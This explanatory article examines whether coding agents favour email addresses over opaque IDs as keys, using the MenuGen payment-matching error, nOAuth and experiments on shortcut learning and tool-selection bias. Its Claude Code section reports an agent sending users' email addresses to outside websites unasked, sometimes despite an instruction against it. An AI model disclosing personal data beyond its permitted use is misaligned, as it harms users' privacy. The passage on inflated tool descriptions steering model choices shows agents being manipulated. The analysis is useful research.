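# Do language model agents favor human-readable fields over opaque identifiers in design choices?

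## What the question asks and when a readable field is the wrong choice

A language model agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing code, querying databases or calling other services. People now use these agents to write whole applications, and much of that work consists of storing records about people or things and retrieving them later. The agent must therefore choose which field identifies the person or thing each record is about. It may choose something a person can read, such as a name or an email address, or a random string generated for the purpose.

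Programmers have argued over that choice for decades, and the standard advice now favors the random string for user accounts. It is less clear whether agents follow this advice, because nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how often an agent favors the readable field when it is the wrong one. An answer has to draw on experiments about related behavior and on single incidents. In one incident, an agent matched purchases made through the payment company Stripe to Google accounts by email address in the app MenuGen. The app's developer, Andrej Karpathy, recounts this in a post that MarketNews carried.

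### A shop with two tables

Suppose a small online shop keeps a table of its customers. Each row is a record and each column is a field.

| User ID | Name | Email | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| u-8Kq2 | Maria Lopez | maria@example.com | ES |
| u-Zt71 | Wei Chen | wchen@example.com | SG |
| u-4mXd | Wei Chen | wei.chen@example.com | CA |

A payment company handles the card payments and keeps a table of its own.

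| Payment | Payer's name | Payer's email | Shop's reference | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Maria Lopez | maria@example.com | u-8Kq2 | €20 |
| P2 | Wei Chen | chenfamily@example.com | u-Zt71 | €35 |
| P3 | Wei Chen | wei.chen@example.com | (empty) | €15 |

To learn who paid, the shop has to join the tables, which means combining records that have matching values in a chosen field. A key is a field whose value identifies exactly one record in a table. Joining on the name gives five matches for three payments, because each payment from a Wei Chen matches both customers with that name. Joining on the email address matches P1 and P3 correctly but misses P2, because the Wei Chen in Singapore paid using a family email address. Joining on the user ID, which the payment company stores as the shop's reference, matches P1 and P2 correctly but misses P3, because the shop's checkout page left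 the reference blank for that payment.

The user ID is an opaque identifier, meaning that it identifies a record without describing it. Names, email addresses and country codes are readable fields, because their values mean something to a person. The most familiar opaque identifier is the UUID, which *RFC 9562* (Davis, Peabody and Leach), the internet standard for UUIDs, defines as a 128-bit value. It is written as 32 hexadecimal digits and four hyphens, for example f81d4fae-7dec-11d0-a765-00a0c91e6bf6. In the random version, 122 of the bits are random, so even among a billion such values the chance that any two match is about one in ten quintillion. Some other versions contain a timestamp, but *RFC 9562* advises programmers not to extract it and to treat every UUID as opaque as far as possible.

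Database designers also classify keys by where their values come from. A natural key is a real-world attribute that identifies a record, such as an email address or a country code. A surrogate key, such as a row number or a UUID, exists only to identify the record. Some writers define "surrogate" more narrowly. *A Bit More On Defining Keys* follows E. F. Codd, who devised the relational model of databases, in holding that users should never see a surrogate. By that definition, an automatic row number is not a surrogate.

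Natural keys are mostly readable and surrogate keys mostly opaque, but there are exceptions. A driver's license number is a natural key, yet most readers learn as little from it as from a UUID. Conversely, *Use of globally unique identifiers (GUIDs) to link herbarium specimen records* gives the example of Uconn:CONN:CONN00050395, a code created to identify a plant specimen, from which a botanist can still read the owner. An agent that avoids made-up identifiers and an agent that avoids unreadable ones would both choose the email address in the shop, so telling them apart requires a case like the license number.

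### Five tests for a field

A field that is to identify a customer across both tables should pass five tests:

- It is unique: no two customers have the same value.
- It does not change, and nobody gives an old value to a new customer.
- Every record has it.
- Both systems hold it.
- Nobody can claim another customer's value.

An identifier can fail to be unique in two ways. If one value points to two things, a program merges them, and if one thing has two values, the program splits it. *Identifiers for the 21st century* (McMurry, Juty and colleagues, 2017), a set of lessons for people who run biological databases, distinguishes the two and gives examples of each. In one merge, a new chemical gets an old ID and a chemist puts the wrong substance into a reaction. In one split, a researcher misses a discovery because she does not realize that two addresses lead to the same entry. In the shop,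 a merge would show one customer another's orders, while a split would hide part of a customer's history.

The fields come out as follows. The country code appears twice, because the answer depends on what it has to identify.

| Field | Unique | Does not change | Every record has it | Both systems hold it | Nobody can claim another's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | No | No | Usually | Usually | No |
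| Email address | Often | No | Usually | Usually | Only if someone trustworthy checks it |
| Country code, for a customer | No | No | Usually | Usually | No |
| Country code, for a country | Yes | Nearly always | Yes | Yes, if both use the same standard | Yes |
| Random user ID | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the shop passes it on | Yes, if the shop's server supplies it |
| Session ID | Yes | No | No | Rarely | Only while it stays secret |

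Email addresses are the hard case because they so often work as identifiers. The best-documented arguments against using them this way come from OpenID Connect, the protocol behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". After a login, the identity provider (Google, for example) sends the shop a small record about the user. A sample record in *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (Sakimura, 2023) includes the subject value 248289761001, the name Jane Doe and her email address, so whoever writes the shop's code can see both the subject value and the email address. Only the subject value, combined with the name of the provider that issued it, is guaranteed to be unique and never reassigned. The specification forbids the shop from using the email address as a unique identifier, because the user may change it and the provider may later give it to another person.

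An email address can pass from one person to another, and several accounts can share one address. In *The False Identifier Anti-pattern*, written for Microsoft's identity blog, Dingle (2023) imagines a Fred Smith who leaves a company and a Frida Smith who joins it and receives his old address. Any application that recognizes people by email will then show Frida his data. In another of Dingle's examples, an accountant uses one address for four accounts at three companies, and a careless application treats the accounts as one. An attacker could also claim the accountant's address by registering an organization with the identity provider and entering the address there, and could then possibly reach all three companies' data through that application.

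Since March 31, 2026, Gmail users in the United States have been able to change their address and keep their account. *Supporting Google Account username change in your app* (Reimers, Steier and Strickland, 2026) explains how this affects sites that identify users by email address. Google keeps sending a site the old address as long as the user's earlier permission to the site stands. If the user has withdrawn that permission and then signs in again, Google sends the new address, and the site may fail to recognize the user, open a second account and leave the existing data out of reach. Because the failure is delayed, a developer who tests the login a few times will see it work and can easily miss the problem.

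A random user ID avoids these problems, but the other system may not have it. Stripe provides a client reference field for this purpose. According to Stripe's *The Checkout Session object*, the field may hold a customer ID or a cart ID and lets a business reconcile a payment with its own records, but it may also be empty. If the shop's code leaves it empty, the email address may be the best remaining link. Similarly, the site has no Google subject value for customers who signed up with an email address and a password, as Reimers and colleagues note, and has only the address to identify them.

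A random ID also isn't a password. Davis and colleagues say programmers must not treat possession of a UUID as permission to see anything. If a checkout page accepts whatever user ID the browser sends, anyone who has another user's ID can act as that user, even if the ID is random.

Session IDs show that an opaque field can still be the wrong choice. A session ID is a long random string that a website gives to a browser to recognize the same visitor between clicks. Security guidance from UT Austin tells developers to issue a new one after each login, and OWASP's *Testing for Session Fixation* lists the failure to do so as a vulnerability, because an attacker who planted a known session ID before the login could take over the session afterward. Although session IDs can look as much like permanent identifiers as UUIDs do, they change by design, so a shop that filed payments under them would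 lose track of a customer at the next login.

Country codes are the opposite case. They are useless for telling customers apart, but the two-letter code is a very good key if the shop has a table of tax rates with one row per country. McMurry and colleagues recommend opaque identifiers in general, but they allow meaning in an identifier when it is indisputable, will not change and is useful to whoever uses the data. Country codes nearly meet these conditions, though states occasionally break up or change their names. Replacing the code with a UUID would bring the shop little benefit and make the tax table harder to check by eye.

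### What counts as readability bias

Readability bias means choosing a readable field more often than its fitness for the task warrants, so an agent shows no bias when it uses the country code as the key of the tax table or falls back on the email address to place payment P3. A single bad choice does not establish bias, since a careless agent will err in both directions. Suppose the opaque field is fitter in 100 tasks and the readable field is fitter in another 100. An agent that chooses wrongly 30 times in each set is poor at choosing keys, but one that wrongly chooses the readable field 50 times and the opaque field 10 times is biased toward readable fields. When both fields are equally fit, neither choice is a mistake, and bias would appear as a share of readable choices well above one half.

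Even if agents clearly favored readable fields, we would not know why, and any remedy depends on the cause. At least four different causes could lead an agent to write the same line of code with the same email address in it.

### Four explanations

The agent may prefer readability itself, even when both fields pass the five tests equally well. This would be an inductive bias, a learner's tendency to choose one rule over another when both fit the evidence it has seen. It would be related to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that works only in familiar cases. To isolate this preference, an experimenter would need two equally suitable fields, no convention among human programmers for choosing between fields of that kind, and a task in which the agent only has to write a column name. If the agent still favored the readable field, none of the other explanations would account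 for it.

Habit is the explanation with the most circumstantial support. Language models learn to program largely from code that people wrote, and people have long used email addresses as keys. In 2014, the Android Developers Blog advised developers to use the Google account ID as the primary key and store the email address as an ordinary field. Twelve years later, Reimers and colleagues gave the same advice. In between, Dingle quoted a 2019 standard for academic logins on "terrible but deeply cemented practices such as misuse of email addresses". SlashID, a vendor of login software, counts reliance on the email address among the most common faults in sites that use OpenID Connect. These sources show that people have the habit, but it is an inference that agents have inherited it. Stripe's *You can't whisper at an AI agent* makes that inference more plausible. It reports that agents were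 connecting to older versions of the company's programming interfaces, against its recommendations and without their users' knowledge. However, those agents were making outdated choices of interface, which is different from choosing a key.

If an agent chooses readable fields out of habit, its choices should follow common programming practice more closely than readability. It should choose an email address to identify users much more often than an equally readable field that programmers seldom use as a key, such as a customer's nickname. An experimenter could also keep the column name "email" but fill the column with meaningless strings. An agent acting from habit would probably still choose that column, while one that favors readable values should choose it less often.

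The agent may also be avoiding strings that it copies badly. A UUID usually has 36 characters, and a single wrong character makes it point to nothing or, very rarely, to another customer. If an agent is prone to such errors and has to type the value itself, it would be sensible to look up a customer by email address, and the choice would reflect its poor copying. This explanation doesn't apply when the agent writes a join, because it types only the column names and the database compares the values. The explanation can be tested by giving the agent the same two fields in two tasks, one where it writes a join and one where it must enter the value in a tool call. If the preference appears only when the agent types the value, and weakens when the opaque identifiers are four characters long, it comes from difficulty with copying.

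Finally, the records may share no identifier for the agent to choose. This can be tested by adding the user ID to the payment records and seeing whether the agent uses it. If the email address then disappears from the code, the agent had been using it for lack of an alternative, not because of a bias. An agent that receives two finished data files has to work with the fields they contain. But an agent that builds the shop's checkout page decides whether to fill in the client reference, so if it leaves that field blank, it has caused the identifier to be missing. When an agent wrote the whole application, it therefore makes sense to check the code that creates the payment before the code that matches it to a customer.

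Preference and habit will be the hardest explanations to tell apart. Programmers may have settled on email addresses partly because they are readable, so a model trained on their code could learn both the convention and the preference behind it. An agent may also have several reasons for its choices, copying an old pattern in one file and avoiding a long string in the next. Fields with no precedent in human code are the best way to distinguish preference from habit, but agents are least likely to encounter them in ordinary work.

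## Two incidents in which a coding agent used an email address

There is one well-described case from ordinary work of an agent using an email address where a user ID belonged. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made MenuGen, a web app that takes a photo of a restaurant menu and generates a picture of each dish. He left all the coding to the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's model Claude 3.7. His *Vibe coding MenuGen* goes through the project service by service and gives the fullest account of the error. He told the story again on April 20 at a conference that the venture capital firm Sequoia held in San Francisco (Sequoia, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). Karpathy's *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026) contains a summary of the talk written by a model and a transcript cleaned up by the same model. All the versions agree on what went wrong.

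### Matching payments in MenuGen

MenuGen's users sign in with a Google account through Clerk, a third-party sign-in service that Claude had suggested. To pay for the images, they buy credits on a checkout page run by the payment company Stripe, where they enter an email address. Once the payment succeeds, the app has to determine which user should get the credits.

The agent's code did this by looking for the user whose Google account had the same email address as the Stripe payment. But buyers can enter any address at checkout, and many people have separate work and personal addresses. If the two addresses differ, the code finds no matching user, and the buyer doesn't receive the credits they paid for. Karpathy noticed the problem while payments were still in test mode, so no customers lost money.

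The following three buyers are invented. Ruth pays from her husband Sam's address, and Sam also has a MenuGen account.

| Buyer | Google address | Address entered at Stripe | Credits bought | Result of matching by email | Result of matching by user ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | ines@example.com | ines@example.com | 50 | Ines gets 50 | Ines gets 50 |
| Tomasz | tomasz@example.com | t.nowak@example.org | 50 | Nobody gets them | Tomasz gets 50 |
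| Ruth | ruth@example.com | sam@example.com | 100 | Sam gets 100 | Ruth gets 100 |

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each spend $5, and that 900 of them are like Ines, 96 like Tomasz and 4 like Ruth. The app takes $5,000 and fails to credit $500 to the people who paid it. The 96 cases like Tomasz's each leave the app with a payment it could not match. The 4 like Ruth's are harder to find, because the app's records show a successful match.

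Testing would probably miss the fault. With these numbers, a single test purchase succeeds nine times out of ten, and five purchases by five different people all succeed 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). A developer who tests alone with one address will see every purchase succeed. A test with two addresses would catch the fault, but only someone who had already thought of the problem would write it.

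In the correct design, the app gives Stripe its own user ID and gets it back with the payment:

1. A signed-in user presses the button to buy credits, and the app's server looks up the user ID that belongs to that login.
2. The server asks Stripe to open a checkout session and includes the user ID in the request.
3. The buyer enters any email address and pays.
4. Stripe notifies the server that the payment has gone through and returns the session record, with the user ID still in it.
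5. The server adds the credits to that user's balance. It needs the email address only for the receipt.

The field for step 2 is `client_reference_id`. It holds up to 200 characters, according to Stripe's *Create a Checkout Session*, so a UUID fits. In step 5 the app reads the ID back from the same field of the session record that Stripe returns. Claude eventually fixed the problem by passing the user IDs in the request's metadata instead, a set of extra labels that a business can attach to a payment. The two methods are equivalent for this purpose.

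### Why the agent may have used the address

An agent might use a readable field out of preference, out of habit, because it has trouble copying IDs, or because it has no alternative. Trouble with copying is the easiest of these four explanations to dismiss here, because Claude was writing code and never had to type out an ID.

The possibility that the agent had no good alternative is much harder to dismiss. The email address may have been the only usable field that both systems already held when the agent wrote the matching code. Google also supplies a name, and Stripe may have the name on the card, but names are worse for matching. MenuGen had a user ID, because Clerk assigns one to every user, but Stripe would have it only if the app had sent it, so using it required a change to an earlier step. An agent with no leaning toward readable fields could easily have chosen the email address.

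The agent may not be solely responsible for that earlier step. Karpathy began the Stripe work by pasting the first snippet from Stripe's introductory documentation into the app, and Claude then fixed the resulting errors. Introductory snippets tend to contain only what a payment needs to go through, and the reference field is optional. If the snippet left it out, nothing would have drawn attention to the gap, because the checkout would take payments without it. The agent could still have added the field, as a competent programmer would have, so the omission is a flaw in the design, but it makes the design weak evidence of a preference.

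When Karpathy pointed out the fault, Claude apologized and immediately rewrote the code to use user IDs. So it knew the technique, at least once somebody had explained why the addresses might differ, but it had not thought of that possibility unprompted. Claude also promised to do it correctly in future, which Karpathy dismissed as "gaslighting".

The email match was also one of many mistakes in the same project. Claude wrote about 1,000 lines of code for Clerk that seemed to rely on discontinued interfaces. It got OpenAI's model names and input formats wrong until Karpathy pasted in the documentation, and it recommended a storage product that he knew was discontinued. An agent that makes this many mistakes will sometimes choose the wrong key through carelessness, not because it favors email addresses. We also can't tell from one app whether it makes the opposite mistake as often, using an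 ID where it should use an email address. People also have little reason to write blog posts about agents that pass the user ID correctly.

The model is also old. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, and Karpathy describes a sharp improvement in coding agents around December of that year, after which he could not remember when he had last corrected one. But in the same talk he presents the MenuGen error as "the kind of mistake agents still make", with no other example, and asks, "Why would you use email addresses to cross-correlate funds?" Whether a late-2026 agent would repeat the error is an open question, but it would be easy to test because the whole task fits in a short prompt.

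### Human developers and the nOAuth flaw

If Claude was following a habit, we should find the same habit in human programmers. The nearest evidence comes from logins, where OpenID Connect forbids sites to identify users by email address, phone number, username or display name. The rule doesn't cover payments, so an app could comply by identifying every user by Google's subject value and still match Stripe payments by email. But the reasons for the rule also apply to payments.

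Many developers broke the rule anyway. In June 2023 Descope, a company that sells login software, disclosed a flaw, which it named nOAuth, in applications offering "Sign in with Microsoft". The flaw allowed the attack that threatens the accountant in Dingle's example. The attacker entered the victim's email address on an account in their own organization, Microsoft did not check who owned the address, and the application gave the attacker access to the victim's account.

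Microsoft responded by withholding unverified addresses from newly registered applications by default, but older applications could keep receiving them. In 2025 another security company, Semperis, tested 104 applications that accept Microsoft logins and found nine still vulnerable.

The consequences of nOAuth are more serious than those of MenuGen. Someone who enters a stranger's address at MenuGen's checkout only buys the stranger some credits, whereas an nOAuth attacker gets the whole account. nOAuth is also more informative about why programmers choose email addresses, because Microsoft sent the opaque subject value in the same record as the email address. The developers had the right field available and still used the email address. They could have done so out of habit, because they liked fields that a person can read in a log, or because they needed to recognize customers who had first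 registered with an email address and a password.

nOAuth gives the habit explanation some support. It shows that professional developers have put the pattern into commercial products, and a model trained on public code has very probably seen it many times.

But such a model was very probably trained on the warnings too. Claude 3.7 came out more than a year and a half after the disclosure, and its training text almost certainly included discussions of nOAuth, the OpenID Connect specification and Stripe's description of the reference field. So we can't predict from the human habit alone whether an agent will follow it or the warnings. Semperis's count also shows that the mistake was far from universal, though developers had had two years to correct it by then. All of this concerns logins, and nobody seems to have counted how often human programmers match payments by email, which is the figure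 to compare with an agent's.

The MenuGen incident is consistent with habit but does little to confirm it. The simpler explanation is that the agent used the field that was already there. The evidence for habit would be stronger if the payment record had contained the user ID and the agent had still matched by email, as the developers behind nOAuth did despite having Microsoft's subject value.

### Email addresses in Claude Code's web requests

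The second incident affected many more people, but it has less to do with choosing between fields. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. On November 5, 2026, a user complained on the software's public issue tracker that the agent had been sending their email address to websites. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code schickte Mailadressen an Websites*, reports that a discussion of the complaint drew nearly 1,000 votes on the forum Hacker News and that Anthropic confirmed the fault. The user also blamed the disclosure for dozens of scam emails a day, but Lazzaroni (2026), in *Claude Code*, points out that nobody has established that connection.

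The agent sent the address in the User-Agent header, a line in every web request that normally names the software making it. Some site administrators want bots to include a contact address there so that they can write to whoever is responsible for a misbehaving one. Wikipedia and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refuse requests from bots that give no contact address, according to OpenNET's *Claude Code раскрывал email пользователя при обращении к некоторым сайтам* (2026), a Russian report on the incident.

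Several users searched their session logs for earlier cases, and Lazzaroni collected what they found. In September a developer reported that Claude Code had sent an address to crates.io, the package registry for the Rust programming language. Another user found nine requests to the SEC's site, which three subagents (helper agents that Claude Code starts for part of a task) made on September 26 and October 3 while researching financial documents. A third counted 15 disclosures across four projects between August and October, to recipients including the SEC and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In one case the agent sent the address six times during a single operation without telling the user. The behavior recurred, but these counts don't measure how common it was, because the people who searched their logs had a reason to do so.

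Lydia Hallie of the Claude Code team gave Anthropic's explanation. Users had complained that the agent made up names for the author line in code comments, so Anthropic added the account's email address to the context, the text the model receives along with the user's request. When the agent wrote its own commands for fetching a page, it sometimes entered the address as the contact. The built-in web tools send a fixed header and did not leak anything.

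Cornelißen reports that, since a version released in August, the context had included an instruction to use the address only to identify the user and not to send it to outside services unasked. The disclosures of late September and early October came after that version, although some of the users may still have been running an older one. Cornelißen thinks the model weighs a written rule against other signals, in this case a website's request for a contact. That is plausible, but the logs record only what the agent sent, and the model would have behaved the same way if it had lost track of the instruction in a long session.

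On November 2, Anthropic released a version with a guard that asks the user before a command sends the address out. The user who complained on November 5 was on a later version. Hallie acknowledged that the guard misses some cases, such as when the agent writes a script and then runs it. Anthropic planned to remove the address from the context. A reader commenting on OpenNET's report asked whether the made-up authors would then return, which seems a fair question.

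The incident is very weak evidence about whether agents favor readable fields over opaque ones, because the agent had no opaque identifier to choose. The header was meant to give the sites a way to reach a person, which a UUID would not have done. An email address was the right kind of value, but the agent should not have sent it without permission. Its alternatives were to ask the user, to leave the contact out and risk a refusal, or to make up an address. An agent that chose user IDs over email addresses whenever they were the better fit could have leaked just as many addresses.

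The incident does show how readily an agent uses a value that is in its context. Anthropic supplied the address for one purpose, and the agent used it for another. Before that, when it had no author's name, it made one up. In both situations it filled a blank with something plausible. The agent that wrote the MenuGen code may similarly have used email addresses because each side of the comparison had one and getting anything else would have taken extra work. That would be a tendency to use whatever value is available, and it would favor opaque identifiers just as strongly in a system where those were the available values.

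A related report comes closer to a real choice, because the agent had an alternative to the address it used. Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, records an author's email address with every change, and many developers set it to a "no-reply" address to keep their own private. Aident AI's *Claude Code Using Your Personal Email?*, a post on the software vendor's blog, describes a July 2026 complaint that Claude Code recorded changes under the account's personal address, overriding a no-reply address the user had already configured. Both values were email addresses, so the case is about privacy and ignored settings rather than readability. It also rests on one user's observation, which Anthropic had not confirmed when the post appeared.

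## Which feature a model uses when two fit equally well

We can't tell from either incident whether the agent favored email addresses or just used what was available. To find out, an experimenter would have to offer a model two features that fit the evidence equally well and see which one it uses. Researchers have run such experiments on image classifiers, on language models and, since 2025, on models that choose between tools, but none compared a readable key with an opaque one. The closest result, from 2026, has a more ordinary explanation than the aversion to IDs it first seems to show.

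### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In the paper's simplest example, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use position instead of shape, so it sorted new pictures correctly when the shapes were in the same positions as before, but did no better than guessing when they appeared elsewhere.

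Both rules fitted every training picture, so the network's inductive bias, not the data, determined which one it learned. More pictures of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that recognized cows but failed on a cow on a beach, and another that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognizing which hospital had taken them. Both did well until someone tested them on pictures that differed systematically from the training data.

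Matching payments by email address fails in the same way when a buyer enters a different address. But the network learned its rule from the star and moon pictures, while Claude did not learn to match by email from MenuGen's payments. If Claude learned the rule at all, it learned it from other people's code, where the rule may have worked well enough. The shortcut in the program therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned one.

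### How well a field predicts and how easily a model picks it up

Which feature a network uses depends on more than how well each feature predicts the answer. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, or how easily the model can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets that let them set the two independently.

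Each item belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and has two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature that the model ought to use. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that the sign of its number gives the class:

ρ = Pr(y = sign(z))

The network never sees the hidden numbers themselves. It sees a list of 100 values, x, made by multiplying each hidden number by a factor α, spreading it along a random direction w and adding the two results:

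x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Raising α_s makes the shortcut more prominent in the input without making it right more often, so the ratio α_s/α_c sets the shortcut's relative availability. Hermann and colleagues then define

shortcut bias = reliance of the trained model − reliance of the best possible classifier

where reliance is how closely the answers follow the shortcut, minus how closely they follow the core feature. The subtraction is needed because the two features are correlated, so even the best classifier makes some use of the shortcut.

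When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks preferred the more available one. They also relied too heavily on a shortcut with a predictivity of only 0.85 when it was 64 times as prominent as the core feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it, and deeper networks were more biased. ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, also favored the larger of two colored shapes in a picture, even when the smaller one was more predictive.

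We can define the same quantities for a key, although this stretches a framework built for two-class problems. A field's predictivity is then the share of payments for which it leads to the right user. In the invented MenuGen example, where 900 of 1,000 buyers used their Google address at checkout, the email address has a predictivity of 0.90. The user ID has a predictivity of 1.00 if the app always sends it to Stripe. Suppose instead that the app sends it with only 800 of the payments. The ID alone is then right 800 times and the email address 900 times, and the best rule is to use the ID when there is one and the address otherwise. If buyers without an ID use their Google address as often as the rest, this rule is right 980 times. An agent that follows it relies partly on the email address but has no readability bias, because relying on the address that much gives the most correct matches.

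Nobody has measured how available an email address is to a coding agent, but its availability is probably high. Habit, easier copying, readability itself and the column's presence in both tables could all contribute, so finding that an agent prefers the more available field would not show which of these explains the preference.

A feature's availability and its correlation with the correct answer are also harder to separate outside artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose with this correlation. If the same holds for keys, a model may pick up email addresses easily partly because they are so often the right choice.

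### Prompts that fit two rules

Language models can pick up a rule from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used this ability to test which of two rules a model follows when both fit the examples. In one version, the prompt contained positive reviews of movies labeled 1 and negative reviews of restaurants labeled 0, so sentiment and subject each predicted the label perfectly. The model then had to label reviews on which the two rules disagree, such as a positive review of a restaurant. For that review, an answer of 1 meant the model was following the sentiment, and 0 meant it was following the subject.

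Each prompt had 16 examples, eight with each label, in random order. Si and colleagues drew three sets of examples for each pair of features and tested each pair on 1,200 items. They scored a rule h by the share of test items on which the model's answer f(x) agreed with it:

h-accuracy = (number of items where f(x) = h(x)) / (number of items)

Because the two rules disagree on every test item, their scores add up to 1. If the model follows the sentiment rule on 900 of the 1,200 items, that rule scores 0.75 and the subject rule scores 0.25. A score of 0.5 means the model has no strong preference.

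They compared the usual label for four kinds of task with simpler alternatives. For reviews, the alternatives to sentiment included length, final punctuation, capital letters and whether a word such as "food" appeared. For toxic comments, the alternatives included the gender or religion mentioned. For yes-or-no questions about a passage and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they included the length of the text and whether the two texts share words.

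The experiment used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Both models strongly favored sentiment over nearly every other feature on reviews, but neither clearly favored any feature on toxic comments. On tasks with two texts, davinci tended to use the simpler feature, while text-davinci-002 tended to use the usual label.

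Si and colleagues then tried to change the preferences. They used meaningful words as labels in place of 0 and 1, added an instruction that named the intended feature, added an explanation to each example, or replaced half of the examples with ones whose labels matched only the intended feature. The table covers attempts to make text-davinci-002 use a different feature when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each figure is the percentage of answers that matched that feature.

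| Intended feature | No change | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations | Half the examples unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or fiction) | 28.7 | 95.5 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| Negation words | 34.7 | 33.8 | 63.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |
| Length | 27.3 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| Shared words | 39.2 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 51.9 |

The model switched easily to genre but not to length or shared words, even when eight of the 16 examples ruled out the alternative. It may prefer features that carry meaning, in which case it might also prefer readable fields. Or GPT-3 may have been bad at comparing lengths or checking whether two texts share words, and a model can't follow a rule it can't compute. The model may also have defaulted to a familiar task, since sentiment is the usual thing to predict from a review, and Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training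 may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. The experiment establishes that the models had preferences, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Nobody appears to have repeated the GPT-3 experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the GPT preference for sentiment only as earlier work, and *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studies only one feature, text length. GPT-3 is too old for its scores to be a guide to how a current agent would behave. The experiment's design would still suit a test on identifiers, in which the example records match on both email address and user ID, and the two fields disagree in the test records.

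### Choosing between tools that do the same job

An agent often has a choice of tools. It sees each tool's name, description and parameters (the values the tool needs), but not its code. If several tools can do the job equally well, any consistent preference must come from what the agent can see or from its training.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, collected ten groups of five interchangeable tools from an online marketplace, for jobs such as weather forecasts and email validation. They wrote 100 requests for each group and ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once. If P_i is the share of requests that went to tool i, the bias toward particular tools is

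δ = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/5|

The value is 0 if all five tools get equal shares and 0.8 if one tool gets every request. Applying the same formula to positions in the list gives the position bias.

All seven models had substantial biases toward particular tools and toward particular positions in the list. Tool bias ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and position bias ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek. When no tool stood out, the models tended to pick one near the top of the list. Most of the newer models favored the same tools, so the preferences were not specific to one company's training.

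The best predictor of a tool's share of selections was how similar its description was to the request, but linear models using this and six other features explained less than 40% of the variation. Blankenstein and colleagues also scrambled the descriptions of tools and parameters, which shifted an average of 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices.

The most relevant test replaced readable tool names with random 20-character strings. In one version, only the most popular tool in each group was renamed. If models avoided opaque strings in general, they should have consistently chosen that tool less often. But changing names had smaller and less consistent effects than changing descriptions, which is some evidence against a general aversion to opaque strings. However, each renamed tool still had a readable description, which a database column called `ref_7` often lacks.

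In another experiment, they trained the small model Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) full of references to one language-identification tool. That tool's share of requests rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Exposure in training can therefore change what a model chooses, as the habit explanation requires, but the tool still received less than the 20% that random choice would have given it.

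The wording of a description can have a much larger effect. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*. They took test cases from a standard benchmark, each with one request and one suitable tool, and added a copy of the tool with an edited description. They ran each case with the two tools in both orders, so that order could not explain the result. They counted a use as correct only if the model called the tool with the right arguments and made no wrong call to it.

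Faghih and colleagues report in a poster that adding a confident claim that a tool was the best choice made GPT-4.1 use it up to seven times as often as the original. Claims of active maintenance and mentions of well-known companies also increased use. With several edits combined, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. In tests of the edits on 17 models, larger models and reasoning models were susceptible too.

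Both descriptions were readable, so these ratios don't measure a bias toward readability. Preferring a tool described as actively maintained isn't clearly irrational if the description is the only information available. The models' mistake was to rely on unsupported claims. This suggests that a comment such as "main customer identifier" beside a database column could strongly affect an agent's choice, whether or not the comment is true.

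### An ID field that models avoided

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) came closer to testing the choice between a readable field and an identifier. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Li and colleagues found 169 different tools called `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters. The recipient's field is named `to` in some and `recipient_id` in others. In August and September 2026, the researchers tested whether such differences affect which tool a model picks, using GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus.

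In each comparison below, the model received a request to send an email and two tools that differed only in the way shown. Each tool came first equally often.

| Change to one of the two tools | How often the models chose the changed tool |
|---|---|
| `to` renamed `receiver` | 35–51% |
| `body` renamed `text` | 46–55% |
| `to` renamed `recipient_id` | 1–10% |
| Optional `cc` field added, request does not mention a copy | 45–63% |
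| Optional `cc` field added, request asks for a copy to someone | 100% |
| `cc` added and `to` renamed `recipient_id`, request asks for a copy | 53–67% for three of the five models |

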